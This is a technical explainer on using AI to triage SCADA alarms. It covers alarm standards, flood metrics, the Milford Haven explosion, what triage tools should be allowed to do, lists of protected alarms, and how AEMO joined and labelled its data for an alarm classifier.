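# AI triage of SCADA alarms using operator actions: reducing overload without hiding critical alarms

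## SCADA alarms, operator actions and alarm overload

Utilities and plants use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area. A SCADA system collects measurements from substations, pumping stations, pipelines and process units, displays them to operators in a control room, and sends the operators' commands back to the equipment. It raises an alarm when equipment or a process departs from normal and an operator should respond within a limited time.

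Each alarm on an old control panel needed its own lamp and wiring. Engineers can now add one in software with a few keystrokes, and over the years they have added a great many. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants. No operator can handle that many, so vendors and researchers offer AI tools that learn from past alarms, and from what operators did about them, to group, rank, explain or hide new ones. To judge such a tool, one needs to know what an alarm is and what record it leaves.

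### One alarm from sensor to log

A hypothetical reservoir supplies a town with drinking water. A sensor measures the depth, and a small computer on the site sends the reading to the control room. An engineer has set the low-level alarm at 1.50 metres (the setpoint). The software waits 30 seconds (the on-delay) before it raises the alarm, so that a ripple does not trigger it. It clears the alarm only once the water has risen 10 centimetres (the deadband) above the setpoint. One morning, demand exceeds what the one running pump can supply, and the level starts to fall by 2 centimetres a minute.

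| Time | What happens | What the event log records |
|---|---|---|
| 06:14:10 | The level falls through 1.50 m | Nothing yet; only the separate history of measurements holds the reading |
| 06:14:40 | The level has stayed low for 30 seconds, so the alarm flashes on the display and a horn sounds | Alarm name, time, priority, level of 1.49 m, state "unacknowledged" |
| 06:15:25 | The operator acknowledges the alarm and the horn stops | Time of the acknowledgement, and the operator or workstation |
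| 06:16:50 | The operator starts the standby pump | The command, the pump, the operator, then the pump's "running" signal |
| 06:47:10 | The level climbs through 1.60 m and the alarm leaves the active list | Return to normal, with time and level |

*Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682, 2022), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, follows the same path and labels its stages normal, unacknowledged, acknowledged and response, and return to normal. The operator also has a deadline. Suppose that taps in the town begin to lose pressure when the reservoir is down to 1.00 metre, and that the standby pump needs five minutes to halt the fall. If nobody acted, the water would reach that depth at 06:39, so the operator must start the pump by about 06:34, just under 20 minutes after the alarm. In the standard's terms, the 1.00 metre mark is the consequence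 threshold, and the time from the alarm to the latest pump start is the allowable response time.

An alarm system, as IEC defines it, includes the event log and a longer-term store of alarm history, and a learning tool has to work from these records. They capture only part of what the operator does. IEC divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. The acknowledgement is some evidence of detection, though an operator may press the button only to stop the horn, and the pump command is evidence of a response. Diagnosis happens in the operator's head and on whatever screens the operator opens, and the alarm log records none of it. The log also doesn't show that the 06:16:50 command was a response to the 06:14:40 alarm, since the operator may have been planning to start that pump at 06:15 anyway.

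Some correct responses to alarms involve no control command. In *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) describe the operators of Fermilab's particle accelerators as the first line of defence for incoming alarms, who call in machine experts when they can't make a repair themselves. In that case the right action is a telephone call, and a triage tool that counted only control commands would class the alarm as unnecessary.

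### Why alarms pile up

Each alarm has a priority, which operators use to decide what to handle first. Engineers assign it during a review called rationalization. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) describes this review as determining an alarm's setpoint, the consequence of ignoring it, the operator action it requires, and its priority. Engineers usually base the priority on how severe the consequence would be and how soon it would occur. Because they set the priority in advance, a reservoir's low-level alarm normally has the same priority on a quiet night as during a regional power cut, when the same reading may matter far more or hardly at all.

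A nuisance alarm is one that sounds without need, sounds too often, or stays on after the operator has made the correct response. Chattering alarms add the most to the count. They switch on and off rapidly because a measurement hovers at its limit. If the reservoir alarm had no on-delay or deadband, and ripples carried the level across 1.50 metres every ten seconds, that one sensor would raise 360 alarms an hour. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), covers the established remedies, which are deadbands, filters, timers and counters. None of these needs AI, and they are worth applying before training a model. Hills, who analysed alarm data from two companies for a University of Southern Queensland dissertation, found that high-frequency alarms corrupt both the data and the performance measures drawn from it. On such a system,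 a tool that cuts the alarm count by 60 per cent may only have identified three bad sensors.

Standing alarms stay active for days or weeks, for instance because a pump is away for repair and its low-flow alarm cannot clear. They do not add to the hourly alarm rate, but they take up lines on the display, and operators learn to ignore them.

Alarms can arrive in a sudden flood because grid equipment is connected, so one fault affects many devices. For example, when a tree touches a transmission line, protective relays open the circuit breakers at both ends, and the relays and breakers each raise an alarm. Current on the line drops below its low limit, voltage sags at neighbouring substations, and transformers further down lose supply, so their backup batteries begin to discharge. A parallel line picks up the displaced load and exceeds its thermal limit. This one event sets off dozens of alarms,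 all of them true. The relay alarm shows what happened, but the overload alarm on the parallel line is the one operators must act on within minutes. A tool that kept only the first alarm of each group would hide the overload alarm.

The size of such floods on real grids is harder to establish. In T&D World's *Five Ways Utilities Can Make Better Decisions*, Everardo Camacho, chief technology officer of Delta Energy, describes hundreds or even thousands of alarms within minutes during major events. He was arguing for software that correlates alarms, and he gives no utility's log to support the figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible for a storm.

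### Benchmarks for alarm load

Nearly all the commonly quoted numbers come from three documents. IEC 62682 reached its second edition in December 2022. Its American counterpart is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), better known as ISA-18.2. Intertek, which sells the standard, lists the 2016 edition as current, but the American National Standards Institute's shop marks it "Historical". EEMUA's guide, publication 191, first came out in 1999 and reached its fourth edition in November 2024, with terms aligned to the standards and new material on remote sites, as Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported.

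A vendor's paper in Digital Refining found similar performance measures in the American (ISA) standard and in earlier editions of the IEC and EEMUA documents. The agreement is weaker support for these measures than it seems, because the ISA and IEC standards are largely based on each other. According to ISA, two chairs of its alarm committee led the work on the first IEC edition. The committee then based its 2016 American edition on the IEC text, and the same two people were to lead the next IEC revision, based on the American edition.

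The figures below come from a table in Chemical Engineering, which Emerson, a maker of control systems, republishes. The magazine describes such targets as based on the three documents and often copied from them. The action limits are examples of what a site might set. Targets for a contract or an AI tool's acceptance test should come from the current editions of those documents, not from a trade table.

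| Measure, for one operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | over 10 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Low-priority share of alarms | about 80% | under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | about 15% | over 25% |
| High-priority share | about 5% | over 15% |

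A rate of 288 alarms a day averages two every ten minutes, about a fifth of the flood threshold. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines a flood as a rate greater than the operator can effectively manage, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. It counts the flood as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between ten and five works like a deadband, which keeps one long upset from showing up in the statistics as several short ones. According to *Facts at your Fingertips*, an operator can possibly keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes, but only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

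Hills found that in real systems the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times what the standards recommend. Against a 5 per cent target, that would be more than a quarter of all alarms. With so many urgent alarms, operators can no longer use priority to decide where to start. This also affects a learning tool, which will often take the recorded priority as an input.

Averages need even more care because they can hide short floods of alarms. A control room could have 200 alarms on its worst day of the month, 150 of them within half an hour, and still easily meet the daily target. Over a thirty-day month, that half-hour fills three of 4,320 ten-minute periods, or 0.07 per cent, so the room also passes the test for time in flood. Only the row for the most alarms in any ten minutes shows the problem. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA 191* (2014) reports a related point from EEMUA's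 previous edition, that steady running and upsets are different situations with different remedies, and sites should measure them separately. EEMUA's current edition still treats workload in the two separately. An AI tool may halve the monthly average without reducing the alarms in that half-hour, when somebody could get hurt.

All these benchmarks measure the load on the operator, so a site could meet every one of them by deleting useful alarms. They were also developed in refineries and chemical works, and IEC writes for "the process industries", so a grid control room that adopts the numbers is using them outside their original setting. ISA (2022) explains in a technical report how to calculate the measures and where the targets come from. A standard specific to SCADA systems took longer, and ISA published the first part, on life cycle and terminology, only this year, according to Control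 Global's *ISA publishes new SCADA systems standard* (2026).

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its full investigation report in 1997. After an electrical storm upset the plant, liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The vessel filled and overflowed into the flare system (the pipework that carries waste gas away for burning), where a pipe gave way. HSE found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is about one alarm every two and a half seconds, or about 25 times the flood threshold.

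The operators' poor view of the process mattered at least as much as the number of alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE's short summary of the case, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated it was open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it would have pointed to the problem. Instead, the operators had individual readings, one of them false, and a list of alarms that moved faster than anyone could read.

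Better filtering might not have prevented this disaster, because HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A triage tool might have shortened the alarm list enough for operators to think. But if its only source for the valve's position was the same false signal, it could have shown them the real position only by checking that signal against the flows and levels around the valve.

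### Accepted ways to keep an alarm off the display

Control rooms suppressed alarms long before anyone proposed letting a model do it, and the standards recognise three methods. In shelving, the operator sets a chattering alarm aside for, say, an hour, and a timer brings it back. In suppression by design, engineers build logic into the control system that hides an alarm under set conditions. For example, it hides a pump's low-flow alarm whenever the pump is stopped on purpose, because low flow is then expected. EEMUA distinguishes bulk suppression, which covers a whole group of alarms at once, from logical suppression, and has a separate section on authorising and controlling suppression. In the third method, maintenance staff take an alarm out of service under a work procedure while they repair its sensor, and it stays off until somebody restores it.

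Shelving an alarm, suppressing it by designed logic and taking it out of service can each hide a real problem. A shelved low-level alarm cannot warn of a true low level while it is shelved. Designed logic hides a true alarm if the signal it relies on, such as "pump stopped", is false. Staff forget to put alarms back into service. But in every case someone can say afterwards who hid the alarm, why, and what should have brought it back. A learned model that hides an alarm because similar ones drew no response in the past fits none of these methods, since no operator chose to hide that alarm and no engineer wrote or reviewed the condition. Deciding what the tool is allowed to do therefore comes before deciding how to build it.

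### Hiding too much and showing too much

Triage can go wrong by hiding an alarm that needed a response or by keeping one that did not. Two measures track these errors. Recall is the share of the alarms needing a response that the tool surfaces, and precision is the share of what it surfaces that needed a response. Take an invented flood of 200 alarms, of which 10 needed a response:

| | Needed a response | Needed none | Total |
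|---|---|---|---|
| Tool surfaced it | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Tool hid it | 1 | 179 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The tool shows 20 of the 200 alarms, a reduction of 90 per cent. Those 20 include 9 of the 10 alarms that matter, so recall is 90 per cent and precision is 45 per cent (9 out of 20). Accuracy, the share of all alarms sorted correctly, is 94 per cent (188 out of 200), but a tool that hid every alarm would score 95 per cent. When few alarms matter, accuracy is close to worthless as a measure, and so is the percentage reduction on its own.

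A needless alarm takes a few seconds of the operator's time, but a hidden one can use up all the time available for a response. Showing every alarm can still cause operators to miss some. A display with all 200 alarms has perfect recall on paper, but the operator reads only a fraction of them, and Milford Haven is an example of what can result. Past some point, low precision reduces recall, because the operator may never see an alarm on the hundredth line of a scrolling list. Operators can also receive too few alarms. In the 2003 blackout in North America, one utility's alarm software stopped working and its operators did not know. The useful comparison is therefore between what operators catch with the tool and what they catch without it.

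Recall also depends on what is counted. Suppose that nine of ten needed alarms came from a single line fault and the tenth from an unrelated overheating transformer, and that the tool hid the tenth. Recall by alarm is 90 per cent, but recall by event is 50 per cent, since the operator never learns of one of the two disturbances. If the tool had instead hidden the ninth alarm from the line fault, recall by event would be 100 per cent and the operator would probably have lost nothing. Developers can report either figure, so readers should check which one is given. Critical alarms, those whose loss or delay could lead to injury, a release, major damage or loss of supply, should be counted separately, because a percentage gives them the same weight as any other alarm.

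The table also depends on knowing which ten alarms needed a response. The log is not enough to determine this, because during an alarm flood, an alarm that nobody had time to read leaves the same record as one the operator read and rightly ignored.

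## Choosing what the tool may do to an alarm

A site can limit a triage tool to writing notes beside alarms, or let it go as far as opening breakers. In the line fault from the previous section, the model might wrongly treat the urgent overload alarm on the parallel line as a harmless consequence of the fault. The harm from that mistake would depend on what the site allows the tool to do.

| Power | What the tool does | What the operator still sees | How to undo it |
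|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Adds the note "expected after line trip" | The alarm in its usual place, with a wrong note | Check the line's current and ignore the note |
| Group | Files the alarm under "line fault" | One heading covering 40 alarms | Open the group |
| Reorder | Moves the alarm to line 90 | The top of the list, and this alarm only after scrolling | Switch to time order |
| Delay | Holds the alarm for three minutes | Nothing, then the alarm | Show it at once, though the lost time is gone |
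| Hide | Keeps the alarm off the display | Nothing, unless the operator opens the hidden list | Restore the alarm |
| Act | Sends a command that adds load to the line | The command and its effects | Send another command, perhaps after equipment has tripped |

The last column applies only if somebody notices the mistake. The operator can compare a wrong note with the measurement because the note appears beside the alarm, but if the tool hides the alarm, the operator has nothing to compare and so no reason to restore it.

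The order is only approximate, because a fluent, wrong explanation could persuade a tired operator to dismiss the alarm, which would do more harm than a ten-second delay. Grouping can also mislead. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), a research review, describes an experiment in which students knew that a test alarm had a 50 per cent chance of being valid. Their confidence in it still rose with the number of other alarms showing. They were not trained operators, but an operator who sees 40 alarms under "line fault" may also accept too readily that all 40 belong there. The heading should at least show the highest priority in the group.

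A site can judge a delay against the time allowed for a response. If the parallel line can carry its overload for ten minutes and the operator needs four to shift the load, the allowable response time is six minutes, and a three-minute delay uses half of it. If the tool acts on the plant itself, the operator may have no time to respond. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

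A tool's permissions may also grow as people get used to it. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by ISA, includes a fictional account of grid operators who find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and finally let them control breakers. Some in the industry welcome giving AI more control. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, treats operators' trust as at least as important as technical capability. A site should grant each permission separately, for named groups of alarms, and decide again before extending any of them.

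### Repairing the alarm system first

Fixing the alarms by conventional means may make most of these powers unnecessary. Engineers delete alarms that need no response, retune the limits and delays of alarms that chatter, and write fixed rules that adjust alarms to the plant's state. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing a more complex AI system.

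Fixed rules can remove many alarms. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes a study in which six two-person crews of nuclear operators each completed 16 trials on a full simulator in Norway. Rules that removed alarms irrelevant to the plant's current mode cut the count by about half. Adding rules that removed redundant alarms increased the reduction to about three quarters. The operators preferred the largest reduction and did not identify any important information that the rules had removed. *Practical alarm filtering* reports that an early filtering program at a chemical plant reduced alarm messages by 90 per cent. Because fixed rules can achieve such reductions, a vendor's offer of a 75 per cent reduction does not show that learning from operators adds anything.

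The simulator study also gives a reason not to treat alarm reduction as the goal. Crews detected and handled the disturbances at every level of filtering, and their measured performance changed little. The study attributes this to well-designed alarm systems, rich displays and the operators' ability to change how they gathered information. With only six crews, it could also have missed a moderate benefit.

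The strongest reason to repair first is that an engineer can read a rule and predict what it will hide. If the rule is wrong, the engineer can find and change the faulty condition. Repair also gives any later model cleaner data and a fair baseline. Neglecting repair can also be dangerous. The consultancy exida reports that the US Chemical Safety Board cited the lack of alarm rationalization and state-based alarms among the factors that contributed to a blowout in Oklahoma.

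Repairing alarms also has drawbacks. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission review notes that adding a deadband in effect raises the alarm threshold, so operators receive less accurate information. Rules that follow plant state take a lot of work, because a change of state can reverse which alarms are useful. In Power Magazine's example, operators of a coal-fired plant normally want to know which fuel equipment has stopped, but just after the plant trips they want to know which is still running.

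A grid changes its arrangement far more often than a power station changes its operating mode. Twenty switches, each open or closed, allow just over a million arrangements. Most never occur, but storms and maintenance produce some that nobody planned for. For example, a rule might hide the low-voltage alarm at substation B whenever the line from substation A is out. This works while A is B's only source. Once crews connect B to a second source, B's voltage should hold when the line from A trips. A low-voltage alarm at B then points to a second fault, but the rule still hides the alarm.

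Engineers can solve part of this by writing rules that calculate, from the current switch positions, which substations should have supply. Such rules cover every arrangement without listing each one, provided the switch positions are correct. They cannot cover failures their designers never imagined, and the simulator study acknowledges that designers cannot anticipate every disturbance. A learned model might help there by linking alarms that have tended to occur together, even if no rule links them. But it has no examples of unprecedented combinations either. It is therefore reasonable to let the model propose groups for failures the rules don't cover, but not to let it hide alarms in those situations, because it has the fewest examples of them.

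### Alarms that no model may hide

Some alarms should stay in view even if the model gives them a low score. The list of protected alarms starts with the site's hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what could go wrong in the plant (too much flow, too little, none) and what would prevent harm. According to ISA (2018), a layer of protection analysis may follow, to determine whether the plant needs an automatic safety system, and alarm rationalization comes later. The layer of protection analysis estimates how much the safeguards reduce risk, and some of those safeguards are operators responding to alarms.

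Suppose a fault that could overfill a vessel occurs once in ten years. An operator can respond to the high-level alarm, and if that fails, an automatic shutdown works 99 times in 100. exida's *Saved by the Bell* uses a 20 per cent chance that the operator fails to respond correctly and in time. With that figure, the expected frequency of an overflow is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years.

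If a triage tool hides the alarm 5 per cent of the time, and the operator does nothing when it is hidden, this safeguard fails 24 per cent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), and overflows become a fifth more frequent. If the tool always hides the alarm, overflows become five times as frequent, happening once in 1,000 years, but the site's safety file still gives the old figure. exida also points out that safety-critical alarms are most likely to occur during major upsets. The calculation should therefore use the rate at which the tool hides the alarm during upsets, which may be much higher than its average over a year.

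The protected list should include every alarm that the analysis credits in this way and any alarm that the hazard study names as a safeguard without giving it a number. The ISA-18.2 standard (ISA, 2016) is a second source, because it puts alarms critical to process safety or human life in a "highly managed" class with extra requirements. A utility should then add alarms whose loss could cut off supply, such as the overload alarm on the parallel line, and alarms for failures of the monitoring itself, such as a dead communications link.

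A power station can check its protected list for gaps against EPRI's *Distributed Control System Alarm Prioritization and Standardization Guide*, which lists the alarms given the top two priorities in past rationalization projects at coal and combined-cycle plants. Copying every high-priority alarm onto the list would be a mistake, though, because real systems have far more of them than the standards recommend, as Hills found.

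Each entry should give the hazard, the expected response, the time allowed and the sensor involved. ISA observes that an entirely new team, far removed from the hazard study, may rationalize the alarms, and that the safety findings do not always reach that team. A vendor training a model is likely to be even further removed from the hazard study.

A fixed check outside the model should enforce the list. After the model has run, the check compares each alarm's name with the list and displays any protected alarm at once. It should also stop the model from delaying a protected alarm, hiding it in a closed group or ranking it too low to be seen. If a protected alarm chatters, staff should repair its sensor under the maintenance procedure, with a named person responsible while it is out of service. The list is only a minimum, because an unlisted alarm can become critical in circumstances that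 no hazard study considered.

### The raw list and the shutdown system

For that reason, operators need access to everything the tool leaves out. The guidelines in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission review distinguish suppressed alarms, which operators can call up, from filtered alarms, which they cannot. They reserve filtering for alarms with no current operational significance, such as low pressure at a pump whose system is out of service. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) is a newer edition of the regulator's guidance.

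The operators in the simulator study did not want alarms removed completely. They worried that the processing logic might be wrong, and they used minor alarms to check that an event was unfolding as expected. They preferred to have low-priority alarms hidden but available on request, rather than shown on a second screen, which they thought might distract them or be mistaken for the main list.

Operators should therefore be able to open the complete alarm list, in time order, with one key press. The list should come straight from the SCADA system, so that it stays available if the tool stops. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This design is meant for security, but it also prevents the tool from deleting the original alarms, because the tool receives only a copy.

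Safety shutdown systems need stricter separation. Emerson's *Alarm Management Meets SIS* describes them as designed to act automatically, usually by shutting down, without waiting for an operator. The overflow calculation multiplied the two failure rates, which is valid only if the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. If the shutdown took its signal from the triage tool, and the tool misjudged the level 5 per cent of the time, a single error would defeat both safeguards. The expected overflow frequency would then rise from once in 5,000 years to about once in 200.

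To guard against such common-cause failures, HSE recommends diverse technology and physical separation, and favours simple technical solutions over complex ones. The tool may read the shutdown system's status but should not be able to trip, reset or bypass it. Even without AI, a shared sensor can cause both safeguards to fail together. *Operator Response to Alarm as Protection Layer* also reports confusion over which instruments to use when several layers need the same measurement. The protected list should therefore name the sensor.

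### The 2025 criteria and a tool that only reorders

The ISA briefing with the fictional grid operators also proposes criteria for acceptable AI use. A working group made up mostly of equipment suppliers developed these criteria, and the briefing carries a notice that it is not an official ISA position. ISA's official paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, followed in November 2025. It raises concerns about safety, reliability and explainability but does not set criteria for permitted uses.

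The working group sorted uses by the criticality of the system under control and by the type of AI. Generative AI includes language models.

| Criticality | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as grid systems whose misuse could cause cascading outages | Guides the operator, who decides | May act in place of the operator |
| Middle | Proposes actions to the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
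| Lowest | May take limited actions on its own | May act fully on its own |

The group draws a "bright line" between the highest and middle levels, beyond which generative AI may not act autonomously. But in the group's own table, a human must make the decision at both levels, and generative AI has some freedom only at the lowest level.

The distinction between the two types is based on determinism. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test its behaviour. The group considers that machine learning can be deterministic and generative AI cannot. Determinism is a weak safeguard for triage, because a deterministic model that hides the overload alarm will hide it again whenever the same inputs recur. One of the briefing's own examples has a similar problem, even though the forecast does not come from generative AI and a human makes the decision.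 An operator raises the load limit for a vehicle-charging station on the basis of a machine-learning forecast, the forecast is wrong, and the feeder disconnects.

The table also lists machine learning as acceptable in advanced safety shutdown systems, which is hard to reconcile with HSE's preference for simplicity. CISA warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.

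A tool that only reorders alarms easily meets these criteria, even in the most critical control room, because a version using a language model only guides an operator who still decides, and a version using other machine learning would be allowed to do far more. The criteria cover commands to equipment and don't limit what a tool may do to the display. But the working group defines its human "command broker" as someone who decides based on process observables, and a reordering tool influences which observables that person sees.

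The tool is advisory only if operators read far enough down the list. In two studies covered by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission review, operators were generally reluctant to retrieve alarms that were out of view, including those further down the same list. Crews training on one new system said that when many messages were waiting, they had no time to go back to them. Suppose a screen shows 30 lines and a flood brings 150 alarms. If the overload alarm is at line 90, it is at the bottom of the third page, and an operator who never scrolls will miss it just as if the tool had hidden it. On a quiet shift with 12 alarms, the tool is advisory because the whole list fits on the screen.

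Under the regulator's guidelines, operators should never have to page or scroll to see high-priority alarms. A fixed panel outside the tool's control would meet that requirement for protected alarms. If the tool can push any other alarm off the first screen during a flood, a site should demand the same evidence it would need before letting the tool hide that alarm.

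## Joining alarm, action and incident records

A model learns which alarms matter from past alarms that someone has already labelled, but no single control-room system holds all the records needed to label them. SCADA stores the alarms and often the commands, but operators write incident reports in another program, and planners keep the outage schedule in a third. These programs run on different clocks and may use different names for the same breaker. Developers have to join the records and then decide which alarms belonged to an event. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because developers usually test a model on labels made the same way as its training labels.

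An Australian project shows what this work involves on a real grid. In 2023 and 2024, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system and wholesale electricity market in the country's eastern and southern states, worked with EPRI and RMIT University on a model that would show operators whether a new alarm belonged to an event and which past incident it resembled. *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3 Control Room of the Future* (Kelly, 2024), written for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the project. The model is small and now dated, and the report is more useful for its account of the data work.

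The team drew on five sources:

| Source | What it holds | Use in the joined record |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA | Alarms and equipment changes, timed to the second | The rows that need labels |
| State estimator | Regular snapshots of the network's layout and measurements | Which equipment was connected to which |
| Operators' log | Notable events, which operators type in as they occur | When something happened, and what |
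| Market incident log | Incidents that AEMO reports to market participants | Which events were serious |
| Outage system | Planned outages, timed to the minute | Which alarms had an innocent cause |

None of these is a full record of control actions. Transmission companies own and switch the lines, so AEMO's operators often respond by telephone or by imposing a constraint, a limit on how the market may dispatch generators. Their logs mention some of these responses. The AEMO model therefore learned from what operators had judged to be an incident, but not systematically from how they responded. Kelly lists suggested actions as a later improvement and notes that they could be built from an existing record of past constraints.

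### One clock, and the operators' view of the alarms

The AEMO sources had timestamps but no consistent time reference, so the team aligned them by hand and drew charts to check the result. A small alignment error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an overload alarm arrives at 10:00:00 and the operator lowers a generator's output at 10:00:25, but the command log's clock is 40 seconds behind. The log records the command at 09:59:45, before the alarm. A program that looks for a response after each alarm would find none and classify this urgent alarm as ignored.

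Developers can measure such an offset from events that appear in both records. A command to open a breaker should produce a "breaker open" signal within a second or two, so the typical gap over a few hundred commands shows how far apart the clocks are. Clocks drift, and technicians reset them, so each week of data needs its own check. Typed log entries need different treatment because operators normally deal with an event before writing it up, so the time of an entry is only the latest moment at which the event can have begun.

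For the trial, the team used two months of data from between April and June 2023, containing 8.8 million alarm records, or about 100 a minute. Most were notices from computer systems, communications links and similar sources rather than true alarms. AEMO's control system already hides records it classes as low priority or superfluous, and the team applied the same filters to the archive so that the model would use what operators had actually seen.

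That was a sensible choice for a tool meant to help with the operators' own list, but it also means the model could never learn that an existing filter was hiding something important. A better archive keeps every record and adds a column showing whether the alarm was on the operator's display at the time, which is needed to distinguish alarms that operators dismissed from those they had no chance to see.

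### Linking alarms to actions, outages and the network

A program needs the network's topology, the map of what is connected to what, to match alarms with operator commands, because related records may not name the same equipment. In the line fault from the earlier sections, the urgent alarm comes from the parallel line, but the operator might relieve the overload by reducing output at a power station 80 kilometres away. The program can link the two records only if the map shows that the power station feeds that line. It should use the map from just before the fault, because any later map omits the tripped line and may therefore lack the path that explains the other alarms.

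AEMO's state estimator could supply such maps. The team extracted the network model and built a graph from it, but the graph used geographic distance and the classifier did not use the graph. Geographic distance is a poor guide to how substations are connected, because substations a kilometre apart may be on separate circuits and a single line may join substations 300 kilometres apart.

Even with good topology data, a link between an alarm and a command is a guess about what the operator was thinking, so it is safer to store the link as a candidate, with the time gap and electrical path, than as a fact. Commands are also scarce. *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection and Event Log Profiling of SCADA Alarms* (Andrade, Rocha and colleagues, 2022) describes operators who, during an outage, use several sources of information to restore service with as few control actions as possible. A well-handled event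 might therefore leave 40 alarms and two commands. If developers counted only the alarms immediately before a command as useful, they would discard much of what the operator relied on.

A breaker that opens for planned maintenance can send the same alarm as one that opens on a fault, a problem Kelly's team ran into during testing. Comparing an unplanned opening with past maintenance, or current maintenance with an old fault, doesn't help the operator, so the prototype showed a flag when an incident matched a planned outage.

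Flagging an alarm is wiser than dropping it because outage schedules are approximate. If a crew opens a breaker at 08:52 for a 09:00 outage, the resulting alarm falls outside the scheduled window. Developers can widen the window by 15 minutes, but if they drop every alarm inside it, they will also drop alarms from genuine faults on the same equipment.

### Labelling the alarms that belonged to an event

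Once the records were joined, AEMO's operators went through them with the researchers and explained what had happened. When the team looked for incidents by searching for peaks in the number of alarms, it found that some major incidents had caused no large spike. The same partners had written software to find such peaks a year earlier, and CSIRO's *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* (2023) describes the results as promising.

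The clearest case is from 8 June 2023. Between 15:00 and 16:00, operators made two entries in their own log and one in the market incident log about a "non-credible contingency". AEMO uses this term for a failure it does not consider reasonably possible under current conditions, such as two lines tripping at once. Alarm activity did not rise much. Three of the alarms that an operator later linked to the incident came within 20 seconds of each other, at about 15:21, and a fourth came seven minutes later. A tool that detected only alarm floods would have missed this incident, and a training set made only from floods would have left it out.

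The team therefore started from the incident log. An operator took an entry, found the matching time in the alarm records and marked the alarms that mattered. Kelly considers this a more efficient use of the operators' time than searching through spikes, and more representative of real incidents. The work was still slow, and the team did not expect to label the whole archive.

To save time, the team also used a program to label alarms. It marked every alarm from the stations involved as part of the incident if the alarm came within 30 minutes before or after the log entry. Kelly acknowledges that this is less accurate. If two stations each send a routine alarm every five minutes, they produce 24 in that hour. If the incident itself caused only five more, 24 of the 29 labels would be wrong. The program also omits any affected station that it doesn't connect with the entry, and it can miss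 the incident entirely if the operator logged it 40 minutes late. Kelly's scheme gives automatic labels less weight than operators' labels, which count in full, and uses the automatic ones partly as a check. He does not state how many of the final labels came from operators and how many from the program.

An incident log contains only the incidents that somebody noticed, however developers link it to other records. If a transformer overheated during a storm and no operator saw the alarm, the log would have no entry for it. The alarm would go into the training data as a "non-event", which is the worst kind of labelling error for a tool that may later hide alarms, because the model would learn to repeat the oversight.

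Independent measurements can reveal some of these cases. Phasor measurement units take rapid readings across a grid on a common clock. *Event Detection and Classification Using Machine Learning Applied to PMU Data* (2024) covers several months of such readings from the western United States, corroborated by utilities' event logs. Developers can also use the readings to check the logs, treating a disturbance with no log entry as a possible missed event. That would catch an unlogged line fault, but probably not the overheating transformer.

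Developers also need a third label, "unknown", for alarms that nobody could judge, such as those left unanswered during an alarm flood. Excluding these alarms slightly reduces the training data, but marking them harmless may introduce false labels.

*Data-driven approach for labelling process plant event data* describes a plant with three years of minute-by-minute readings from 14 sensors but no reliable record of when the equipment had failed. Different ways of labelling the failures produced models that would differ in how well they detected faults in service.

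Two experts may also disagree, and a simple agreement figure can hide this. Suppose two operators label the same 1,000 alarms and each marks 80 as belonging to an event, but only 50 of these are the same. They agree on 94 per cent of all the alarms, because both left 890 unmarked, but on only 45 per cent of the 110 that at least one of them marked. A model trained on one operator's labels could hardly match the other's any better than this, so a site should have two people label a sample before trusting any accuracy figure.

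### The AEMO classifier

The AEMO team ended up with 3,353 labelled records, about one in 2,600 of the original 8.8 million. Of these, 278 belonged to an event. The other 3,075 were labelled "non-event" only because no one had marked them as part of an event.

The model received five facts about each alarm: the substation, the category (such as breaker operation or communications), the priority from 1 to 8, the asset, and whether the alarm had switched on or off. A small neural network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 64 units, combined them into a single output, which the software turned into a yes or no. If each fact enters as one number, the network has about 36,000 adjustable weights, or 11 for every training record, which gives it ample capacity to memorise the records.

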